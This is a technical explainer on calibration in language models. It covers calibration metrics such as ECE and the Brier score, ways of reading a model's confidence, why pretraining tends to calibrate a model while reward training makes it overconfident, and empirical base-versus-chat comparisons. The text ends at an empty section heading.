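# Calibration Loss in Post-Training and When to Consult Base-Model Probabilities

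## What calibration means and how a model's confidence is read

A language model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration helps people decide which answers to act on and which to check first. Models are often fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but the post-training that turns them into assistants often weakens their calibration, so the base model may be a better source of probabilities for some purposes.

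### From next-token predictor to chat model

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$. If there were only four tokens, with logits of 2, 3, 0 and −1, their probabilities would be 26%, 70%, 3% and 1%. To produce text, software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. Before applying the softmax, the software can divide all the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 2 lowers the 70% in the example to 51% but keeps the four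 tokens in the same order. The likelihood of a whole string is the product of its token probabilities.

In pretraining, developers adjust the model to give more probability to the token that actually comes next, over trillions of tokens of existing text. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given only a question, it may answer it or add a second question, as if continuing an exam paper.

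Post-training is all the training done after the base model is finished. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage on long documents. Supervised fine-tuning came next. It is also next-token training, but on example prompts paired with good responses. The model then went through preference fine-tuning, where it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Olmo 3 used direct preference optimization (DPO) for this. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate model to predict people's ratings, then rewards the language model for answers that the separate model rates highly. The last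 stage was reinforcement learning, with much of the reward coming from tasks a program can check, such as mathematics problems. A chat model is a post-trained model that people use through a conversation format.

Developers do not all follow this order. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 7B went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 8B had reinforcement learning before DPO and a further alignment stage at the end. The boundary between base and post-trained models is not always sharp either. The Olmo team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data. The resulting model still counts as a base model because the objective was next-token prediction, but it has already seen a good deal of text that resembles an assistant's output.

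### Measuring the match

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Nobody can check this directly with a finite number of answers, because hardly any two answers share exactly the same confidence. The usual workaround is to sort $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bin:

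$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose two models answer the same twenty questions and get the same fourteen right. Model 1 gives 90% confidence to ten of its answers, of which nine are right, and 50% to the other ten, of which five are right, so its ECE is zero. Model 2 gives 99% to the first ten and 85% to the other ten. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.09 in the first group and 0.35 in the second, so its ECE is 0.22. For Model 1's Brier score, the 90% group contributes 9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.9 and the 50% group contributes 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. The total is 3.4,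 which divided by twenty answers gives 0.17. Model 2's Brier score, calculated the same way, is 0.235.

Now add Model 3, which gets the same fourteen right and attaches 70% to every answer.

| | Confidence on the two groups of ten | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% and 50% | 70% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Model 2 | 99% and 85% | 70% | 0.22 | 0.235 | 0.74 |
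| Model 3 | 70% throughout | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

Model 3 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling a good answer from a bad one. The same is true of a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every morning. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, remark that such base-rate forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that their probabilities do not concentrate on particular outcomes. So a calibration figure alone is weak evidence that a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

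The missing quality is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The last column of the table measures this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Models 1 and 2 have the same AUROC because they rank the answers in the same order. Inflating every confidence value while keeping that order ruins calibration but doesn't change discrimination.

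Whether an overseer needs calibration or ranking depends on how he uses the confidence. If he has time to review ten of the twenty answers and picks the least confident, Models 1 and 2 are equally useful. Now suppose each review counts as a loss of 1, each wrong answer he misses counts as a loss of 5, and a review always catches the error. He should then review any answer with confidence below 80%. With Model 1 he reviews ten answers and misses one error, for a total loss of 15. With Model 3 he reviews all twenty, for a loss of 20. With Model 2 he reviews none, because every answer clears the threshold, and the six errors add up to a loss of 30. Using a threshold assumes that the confidence is accurate, so Model 2 leaves him worse off than Model 3, which cannot rank answers at all, even though Model 2 ranks them as well as Model 1 does.

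The Brier score puts the three models in the same order as these costs, which is no great surprise, since it responds to calibration and discrimination together. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model reports $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is the penalty for misreporting. The second is the uncertainty that remains even with an honest report, and it shrinks when the forecaster manages to sort cases into near-certainties. Model 2 loses to Model 1 entirely on the first term, Model 3 entirely on the second. Because the first term vanishes only at $p = q$, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what she thinks. Gneiting and Raftery call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and a strictly proper one if no other report does as well. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed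 in Terms of Probability*, had this aim when he proposed the score for the US Weather Bureau: he wanted a scheme that forecasters could not beat by hedging. (He summed over both rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2, twice the modern figures.)

ECE is not a proper scoring rule. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a model can push its ECE towards zero by giving the dataset's overall accuracy as its confidence every time. ECE also depends on the bins. If a model gave 50% confidence to half its answers and got 90% of those right, and gave 90% confidence to the other half and got 50% of those right, its ECE would be 0.4 with narrow bins but zero with a single wide bin, because the two errors would cancel. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while others put an equal number of answers in each bin,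 so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

Temperature scaling, a common repair for poor calibration, divides a model's logits by one number before the softmax. The user fits that number on a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The scaling makes the probabilities more or less extreme but does not change which answer ranks highest, so accuracy stays the same.

### Calibrated on which questions?

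Calibration is defined over a set of questions, so a model can be calibrated on one set and not on another. Model 3 gives 70% to everything. On a harder exam where it gets 40% right, its ECE is 0.3, though the model hasn't changed. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, makes this argument against a commercial classifier whose maker advertises calibrated probabilities. Two companies may define spam the same way but receive quite different mail. The classifier gives both companies the same probability for the same message, so its 70% can be calibrated for one company's mail but not the other's. Molas advises users to treat the outputs as scores and refit them on a few hundred of their own labelled examples.

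A model can be calibrated across a mix of topics but miscalibrated on each one. Suppose it gives 70% confidence to a hundred trivia answers, of which ninety are right, and to a hundred medical answers, of which fifty are right. It is perfectly calibrated over the two hundred, but a doctor who relied on the 70% would overestimate the accuracy of the medical answers by 20 percentage points.

### Four ways to read confidence

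The discussion so far assumes that the model's confidence is already known. Confidence can be measured in several ways, and *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) sorts the methods that need no extra training into four kinds. The examples that follow use the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and invented numbers.

The most direct measure of confidence is the probability of an option's token. The prompt lists (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra, (C) Melbourne and (D) Perth and ends with "Answer:". The user reads the logits of the four letters at that position and applies the softmax to those four alone. With the logits from the earlier example, B gets 70%. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) explains why the letters matter. Without them, the model's probability spreads over "Canberra",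 "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" and many other phrasings, so the likelihood of any one string depends on both the model's confidence in the fact and how common the wording is. Longer strings also have lower likelihoods because more token probabilities are multiplied together. However, the 70% is only relative to the options on the list. It also applies only to the point at which the user reads it. If the model has first written out reasoning that ends in "so it must be Canberra", B will get close to 100% however shaky the reasoning was.

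P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, does not require a list of competing answers. The model first answers freely, say with "Canberra". A second prompt repeats the question, gives Canberra as the proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the token for "True", perhaps 80%. The proposed answer need not come from the same model. In a variant, the prompt also shows several other answers that the model produced, so that it can compare Canberra with them. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, instead use the label "P(True)" for confidence that a model reports when prompted to assess its own response.

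Sampled confidence is the share of a model's repeated answers that have the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) draw many answers at temperature 1, use a second language model to reduce each to a short canonical form, and count how many share each form. If thirteen of twenty answers amount to Canberra, six to Sydney and one to Melbourne, the confidence in Canberra is 65%. This share estimates the total probability of all the strings that mean Canberra, whereas the likelihood of a single string covers only one phrasing. Sampling at a lower temperature enlarges the largest group and so raises the measured confidence. If a question has many correct answers, such as a request to name any Australian city, a model could spread its answers over a dozen of them and appear very unsure.

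Stated confidence is what the model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is, such as "Canberra, 90% sure" or "almost certain". It is the only one of the four that an ordinary user sees. The model generates the number token by token, like any other text, and nothing forces it to match the 70% on the letter B. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, propose a hybrid that averages over the digits the model might have written. If the tens digit was 9 with probability 0.6 and 7 with probability 0.4, and the units digit was certain to be 0, the confidence becomes 82% instead of 90%.

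Option-token probabilities, P(True) and the digit-averaging hybrid require the logits, or at least the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) of a few tokens. Sampled and stated confidence require only text. Every logit is available for an open-weight model, but companies that sell access to closed models provide less. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return log-probabilities for the twenty most likely tokens at each step, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return five and only in some configurations, and Gemini models from 3.0 Pro onwards and all Claude models return none. A user without log-probabilities can still ask for the letter a few hundred times and count the answers, if the service allows temperature 1.

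A model can be well calibrated by one of these readings and badly by another, so a claim that a model "is calibrated" means little unless it specifies the reading, the set of questions, and the version of the model. Base and chat models can each yield all four numbers, though a base model needs a prompt, typically a few solved examples, that makes an answer the natural continuation. A base version is not always available; Ettinger and colleagues note that none has been released for Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open-weight model. When both are available, someone with a chat model's answer has to decide whether to take the confidence from the chat model, which wrote the answer and is usually more capable, or from the base model, whose probabilities reward-based training has not changed.

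## Why next-token training tends to calibrate a model and reward training does not

Pretraining scores a language model on the probability it gave to the token that came next, while reward training scores it on the answer it produced. A model gets the best pretraining score when its probabilities match real frequencies, but it usually does best in reward training by always giving the answer most likely to earn the reward. Both claims have short proofs, but applying them to an actual model requires further assumptions, some of which nobody has proved.

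### Log loss as a scoring rule

Pretraining minimises the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A model that gave it 70% has a loss of 0.36, and a model that gave it 1% has a loss of 4.6. Suppose that token $k$ follows a certain context with frequency $q_k$ and the model gives it probability $p_k$. The expected loss is

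$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k + \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

The first sum on the right does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which measures how far $p$ is from $q$. Since $\log x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$,

$$-\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k} \le \sum_k q_k \left(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\right) \le 0.$$

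The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if $p = q$. This makes the log loss a strictly proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. The losses on an answer's tokens add up to the answer's negative log-likelihood, so the same argument applies to whole answers.

A model that reached this minimum would give every string its true frequency. It would also be calibrated about meanings, because the probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of the strings that express it. No real model reaches this minimum, and a model that reaches the lowest loss it can need not be calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Half the cases are noes, spread evenly over values of $x$ from −3 to 1, and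 half are yeses, spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true chance of a yes is 0 below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. The S-curve with the lowest log loss climbs from about 19% at −1 to about 81% at 1, so just below $x = 1$ it gives about 81% where the truth is 50%. Logistic regression can also predict 50% everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated but has a higher log loss.

Users care about the total probability a language model gives to all phrasings of an answer, but the model never outputs that total, so no term in the loss scores it directly. A model could also be well calibrated across all tokens, most of which are routine grammar and punctuation, but poorly calibrated on the few that decide an answer.

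### Calibration as having no easy improvement left

The S-curve's predictions could be improved by replacing each one with the frequency of yeses among the cases that received it. Błasiok and colleagues state that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no remapping of its outputs would lower its expected loss under a strictly proper scoring rule. For example, if the cases with output 0.4 turn out yes 30% of the time, changing 0.4 to 0.3 lowers the loss. No change to that output would lower the loss if they turned out yes 40% of the time.

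Logistic regression cannot perform such a remapping, but a neural network can perform a simple one with a few extra layers, so long training should make most of these corrections. This is a heuristic, and it holds only if training lowers the loss on new data as well as on the training data. Błasiok and colleagues point out that developers trained an earlier generation of image classifiers on small datasets until the networks reproduced the data, and those classifiers were poorly calibrated. Language models train on so much text that the two losses are nearly equal. Nakkiran and colleagues add that language model developers monitor the loss on new data and stop before it rises, whereas people who train classifiers care about accuracy and often keep training.

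Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They take all the strings to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$, and rescale the whole distribution to sum to one. At $s = 1$, the derivative of the log loss with respect to $s$ is the model's total probability for those strings minus their actual frequency. If the two differ, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss, so training has not reached a local minimum. The argument covers one threshold at a time, so it is weaker than a claim about ECE. They also show that a base model calibrated in this sense must get some facts wrong, because it cannot infer them from the training text. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the base model to be wrong on at least 20%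 of birthdays.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues extend this idea to the meaning of whole answers. They use a function that sorts strings into groups by meaning, for instance putting all strings that mean Canberra in one group and all strings that mean Sydney in another. The model's confidence is the total probability of the most probable group. Sampled confidence estimates this total. Any sorting function can be used, and a model may be calibrated under one grouping but not another.

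Next they define a family of adjustments. Each adjustment multiplies the likelihood of every string in the largest group by a factor that depends on the level of confidence, then rescales the likelihoods of all strings to sum to one. They call a model locally loss-optimal if no adjustment lowers its expected log loss. Their Theorem 7 states that a model is perfectly calibrated under a grouping if and only if it is locally loss-optimal for that grouping's adjustments. This holds for any model, any grouping and any set of questions.

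Their example is a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the largest group's likelihoods by 0.64 brings the group from 70% down to 60% after rescaling. The correct string becomes less likely on the 60% of questions where it lies in the group and more likely on the other 40%. The average change in log loss per question is

$$-0.6 \log\frac{0.6}{0.7} - 0.4 \log\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx -0.023,$$

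so the overconfident model was missing an improvement. The general proof looks at very small adjustments. Their effect on the loss at each confidence level is proportional to the gap between confidence and accuracy there, so no small adjustment helps only if every gap is zero. Because the log loss is convex in the logits, large adjustments cannot help at that point either.

Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If the best adjustment would reduce the log loss by $G$ per question, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is at most $\sqrt{G/2}$. The gap can therefore be 10 percentage points when the best adjustment would reduce the loss by only 0.02. An error that would matter a good deal to an overseer adds very little to the log loss, so training has to be thorough to remove it.

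### From the theorem to real models

Two further claims are needed to get from Theorem 7 to the conclusion that an actual model is calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues present them as conjectures with partial support.

One assumption is that after pretraining, no easily learned adjustment would lower the loss further. A related theorem supports this. It shows that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then none of those adjustments would improve a somewhat larger network that has the lowest loss possible for its size. But training may not find that network. The assumption also has to hold separately for each kind of question, such as trivia or school mathematics, and not only on average over the training text.

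The other claim is that a language model finds the adjustments easy to learn if it can predict its own spread of answers. The difficulty is that the model writes one token at a time, so it has to start making Canberra-type answers less likely with the very first token. Let $m$ be the factor that the adjustment applies to the largest group, and let $g_i$ be the chance, given the text up to and including token $z_i$, that the answer will end up in that group. The adjusted probability is then

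$$p_{\text{new}}(z_i) \propto p(z_i)\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\,g_i\bigr].$$

Suppose the model starts its answer with "Canberra" 40% of the time, "Sydney" 10% and "It's" 50%. Suppose also that answers starting with "It's" go on to name Canberra 60% of the time. The model's total confidence in Canberra is then 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%. With $m$ = 0.643, the term in brackets is 0.643 for "Canberra", 1 for "Sydney" and 0.786 for "It's". After rescaling, the three openings have probabilities of 34%, 13% and 52%. Applying the same formula after "It's" brings the total for Canberra to exactly 60%.

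To do this, the model needs a good estimate of $g_i$ at every token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given those estimates, a small circuit added to the model can compute the adjusted probabilities. They do not prove that training would find the circuit. For practical use, they simplify the condition to whether the model can predict, from the prompt alone, how its answers will be distributed over the groups. This does not require identifying the right answer, so a researcher can check the condition without an answer key by training a small add-on to predict the model's answer distribution.

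The conjecture yields three predictions:

1. Base models should be calibrated about the meaning of their answers when they answer directly, whether in a word or a full sentence.
2. Reward training may break this calibration. The link between calibration and loss depends on a proper loss such as the log loss, and RLHF, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks do not minimise one. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after them, but it doesn't rule it out.
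3. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, may break calibration even in a base model. On a hard mathematics problem the model usually cannot predict its final answer until it has done the working, which is also why the working helps.

Their own experiments mostly agreed with all three.

The conjecture covers only the model's confidence in its most likely answer. Calibrating the whole distribution, including the second and third answers, would require far more adjustments than a model could plausibly learn. The conjecture also assumes that the questions resemble the training text and that the text gives the right answers. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because a model that matches the frequencies in human writing will give the popular mistake a high probability. The theory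 does extend to several kinds of question at once, provided the model can tell them apart. For example, a base model that can recognise a medical question should not offset overconfidence in medicine with underconfidence in trivia.

### What a reward does to the same probabilities

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer $y$ and receives a reward $r(y)$. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, so for each prompt training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

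$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the objective is the same for human preferences and for checkable tasks, with only the source of the reward differing. The starting model is often one that has already had supervised fine-tuning, but the effect is easiest to see if it is a calibrated base model.

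The best $\pi$ follows from moving the reward inside the logarithm:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = -\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta \log Z,$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, the optimum is $\pi = \pi^*$. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

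The result is much older than chat models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to control theory. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. This interpretation is mathematically sound, but the updated distribution is sensible only if the reward is scaled sensibly. With $\beta$ = 0.1, a difference of 0.4 in reward counts as evidence of about 55 to 1.

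Suppose 70% of patients with a given set of symptoms have flu and 30% have a bacterial infection. A calibrated base model gives the two diagnoses probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the reward is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, the average rewards are also 0.7 and 0.3. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the weights are $0.7\,e^{7} \approx 768$ for flu and $0.3\,e^{3} \approx 6$ for the infection, so the new probability of flu is 768/774, or about 0.99, even though a diagnosis of flu is still right only 70% of the time.

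| Strength of penalty | Probability given to flu | Sampled diagnosis is right | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 58% | 0.61 |
| β = 1 | 0.78 | 61% | 0.63 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.84 | 64% | 0.67 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.95 | 68% | 0.91 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.99 | 70% | 1.46 |

The model in the last row of the table has the highest expected reward. The base model diagnoses flu 70% of the time and is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while a model that always says flu is right 70% of the time. Without the penalty, the expected reward is an average of the rewards weighted by $\pi$, so it is highest when all the weight is on the answer with the largest reward. The log loss, in contrast, grows without limit as the probability the model gives to something that does happen approaches zero, so a model that minimises it keeps 30% on the infection.

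Reward training makes a model overconfident where real uncertainty remains. The averages matter in this example because the model cannot tell the patients apart. If it could use another symptom to tell who has the infection, the reward would push it towards the right diagnosis for each patient, and its near-certainty would be justified.

Declining to answer does not help the model either. Kalai and colleagues observe that if a correct answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0, some guess always has at least as high an expected score as abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so that answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. With $t$ = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Training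 with this rule would reward a model for learning whether its chance of being right is above 75%, but not for distinguishing 80% from 95%.

### Where training departs from the formula

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, make the stronger claim that under a correctness reward with no term that rewards variety, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof shows that such a model is optimal, but not that every optimal model does this. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) notes that once all the probability is on correct responses, any way of dividing it among them earns the same reward. It attributes the concentration to how training proceeds. In an idealised model of training without a KL penalty, the correct response that starts out most likely ends up with all the probability.

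The formula for $\pi^*$ also implies that concentration isn't inevitable, because two responses with equal rewards keep their original ratio. But a real network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training with a small $\beta$ then favours whichever available distribution gives correct answers slightly more often, however far it is from the base model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune, because maximising expected reward itself drives the collapse.

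This concentration harms calibration when it moves probability from one meaning to another without a matching gain in accuracy. It can be harmless when it only changes the wording. If the model used to phrase the answer "Canberra" in twenty different ways and now uses one, its likelihoods for strings have changed a lot, but its confidence in the answer may be the same.

Preference fine-tuning can produce this kind of shift even when the reward model matches people's preferences perfectly. In most reward models, the difference in reward between two answers is the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other. If 60% of people prefer the first answer, the odds are 1.5, and the formula multiplies the starting model's odds by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If the starting model gave the two answers equal probability, then with $\beta$ = 1 the first answer gets 60%, the same as the share of people who prefer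 it. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the factor is $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, and the first answer gets 98%.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this excess over the human proportion "preference collapse". They argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. The algebra explains the excess on pairs of answers that people have compared, but it is an empirical claim that the effect extends to exam questions no rater saw.

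### When a temperature can undo the change

Temperature scaling can repair calibration only if training changed the probabilities in roughly the way that a lower temperature would. In one special case, the match is exact. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study a model whose reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the base model gave it. The optimum is then

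$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\log \pi_0(y)/\beta} = \pi_0(y)^{1 + 1/\beta},$$

which is the base distribution at a temperature of $\beta/(1+\beta)$, applied to whole answers. Raising the result to the power $\beta/(1+\beta)$ recovers the base distribution.

A reward for correctness comes close to this if the base model is calibrated, because an answer's average reward then rises with its base probability. In the flu example, dividing the trained model's logits by a temperature of 5.72 restores 70% exactly. The table shows the results of applying the same temperature to two other questions that each have two possible answers, again with $\beta$ = 0.1.

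| Base probability of the likelier answer | After reward training | After dividing the logits by 5.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 77% | 55% |
| 70% | 99.2% | 70% |
| 90% | 99.996% | 86% |

The repair is good but imperfect, because the base model's log-odds grow without limit as it approaches certainty, while the difference between the average rewards can never exceed 1. An experiment by Kadavath and colleagues gives this picture some practical support. Their model, trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless, looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected its calibration on several different tasks. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could repair.

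Reward training can change the order of a model's answers when the reward depends on something other than the chance of being right. Suppose the base model gives two answers 60% and 40%, but raters like the second one's tone and give it an average reward of 0.7 against 0.5. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the first answer falls to about 17%. Temperature scaling can't reverse this, because it never changes the order of the answers. Even when the order survives, a bonus that varies from question to question can give the same final probability to a 70% answer to one question and a 95% answer to another. The base model's probabilities then hold information that the chat model's have lost.

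Another obstacle is that software applies temperature to one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that this differs from sharpening the distribution over whole answers. Suppose token *a* has a probability of 40% and leads to one answer, while token *b* has 60% and leads to three answers of 20% each. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives 0.16 for the answer that begins with *a* and 0.04 for each of the others, so *a* ends up with 57%. Squaring at the first token instead gives *a* only 31%. The two procedures agree if the answer is a single token, such as an option letter, but for longer answers, raising the sampling temperature will not exactly reverse the effect of reward training.

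### What the theory leaves open

Like pretraining, supervised fine-tuning minimises the log loss, so Nakkiran and colleagues' argument could apply to it too. But a proper loss pushes a model to match the data it trains on, and fine-tuning data need not reflect real frequencies. In the flu example, suppose developers sample one diagnosis per patient from the base model, keep only the correct ones, and fine-tune on those. Correct flu diagnoses make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all the samples, and correct infection diagnoses make up 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Flu accounts for 84% of the remaining samples, so a model that fits this data perfectly will give flu a probability of 84%.

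Huang and colleagues analyse a procedure that filters by the model's own likelihood instead. It draws several answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest base probability, and fine-tunes on it. With three draws, the answer with 70% base probability is kept unless none of the draws produces it, so it makes up 97% of the data. Both procedures minimise a proper loss but make the model overconfident about the original questions. Fine-tuning sets are also far smaller than pretraining corpora, and developers may train on them several times, so low training loss is less likely to mean low loss on new data.

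A reward can also be a proper scoring rule. If the model writes a probability next to its answer and is penalized by the Brier score of that number, its best policy is to write the true chance that the answer is right. Ma and colleagues show that training for both calibration and accuracy can cause a conflict. If a model is overconfident and its more confident responses tend to be the right ones, a training step that reduces its overall confidence also makes those responses less likely. This result assumes that both objectives act on the same outputs, and Ma and colleagues propose training the answer and the written confidence on separate rewards. Even if that works perfectly, it calibrates only the written number. The model's answer probabilities can still collapse onto the most likely answer, so it could write "70%" after an answer that it would give 99 times out of 100.

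## Base and post-trained models compared on questions with known answers

The theory suggests that a base model's probabilities should be close to calibrated on ordinary questions and that reward training may worsen their calibration. Researchers have tested this by giving the same questions to a base model and the chat model its developer built from it. In most of these comparisons, the chat model is worse calibrated. The increase in ECE ranges from zero to about 63 percentage points, depending on the model, the questions and how the researchers measured confidence.

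### The first comparisons

Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that large base models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, as long as each option was labeled with a letter, and that calibration improved with model size. Their RLHF model's calibration looked much worse until they applied temperature scaling.

The best-known before-and-after comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, and recorded the probability GPT-4 gave to each of A, B, C and D. The expected calibration error (ECE) over these probabilities was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training.

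The second figure is worse than it looks, because most of the probabilities in a four-option test are close to zero and easy to get right. Suppose a model always gives 100% to one option and is right on 86% of questions, about what GPT-4 scored on the whole of MMLU. A quarter of its probabilities are then 14 points too high, and the other three quarters, all zeros, are about 5 points too low, so its ECE is 0.07. The post-trained GPT-4 had about the same ECE as this model, unless OpenAI's subset was much harder than the full test.

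The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the loss of calibration came with no gain in accuracy. However, this evidence covers only one model and one set of questions, and OpenAI disclosed very little about the post-training.

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured calibration at each stage of training. Its pretraining experiments used Pythia, a family of eight open models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Every size had an ECE below 0.1 when predicting the next token of ordinary text. On MMLU, accuracy stayed only slightly above chance at every size, but ECE fell steadily as size increased because the larger models gave lower probabilities to their answers.

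To study post-training, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, on prompts paired with responses for three epochs, or passes through the data. They used Alpaca, a dataset other researchers had generated with an OpenAI model, and OpenAssistant, which thousands of volunteers wrote. They cut the two datasets to the same size for the comparison. They then measured calibration on ordinary text, on the first token of names in Wikipedia passages, and on MMLU.

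Fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most. Fine-tuning on OpenAssistant did less harm and even improved calibration on MMLU after one epoch, though ECE rose quickly in later epochs. Further training the Alpaca model with RLHF hardly changed its calibration. This result fits poorly with the theory, which gives more reason to expect calibration loss from the reward stage than from the supervised stage.

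### Open-ended questions

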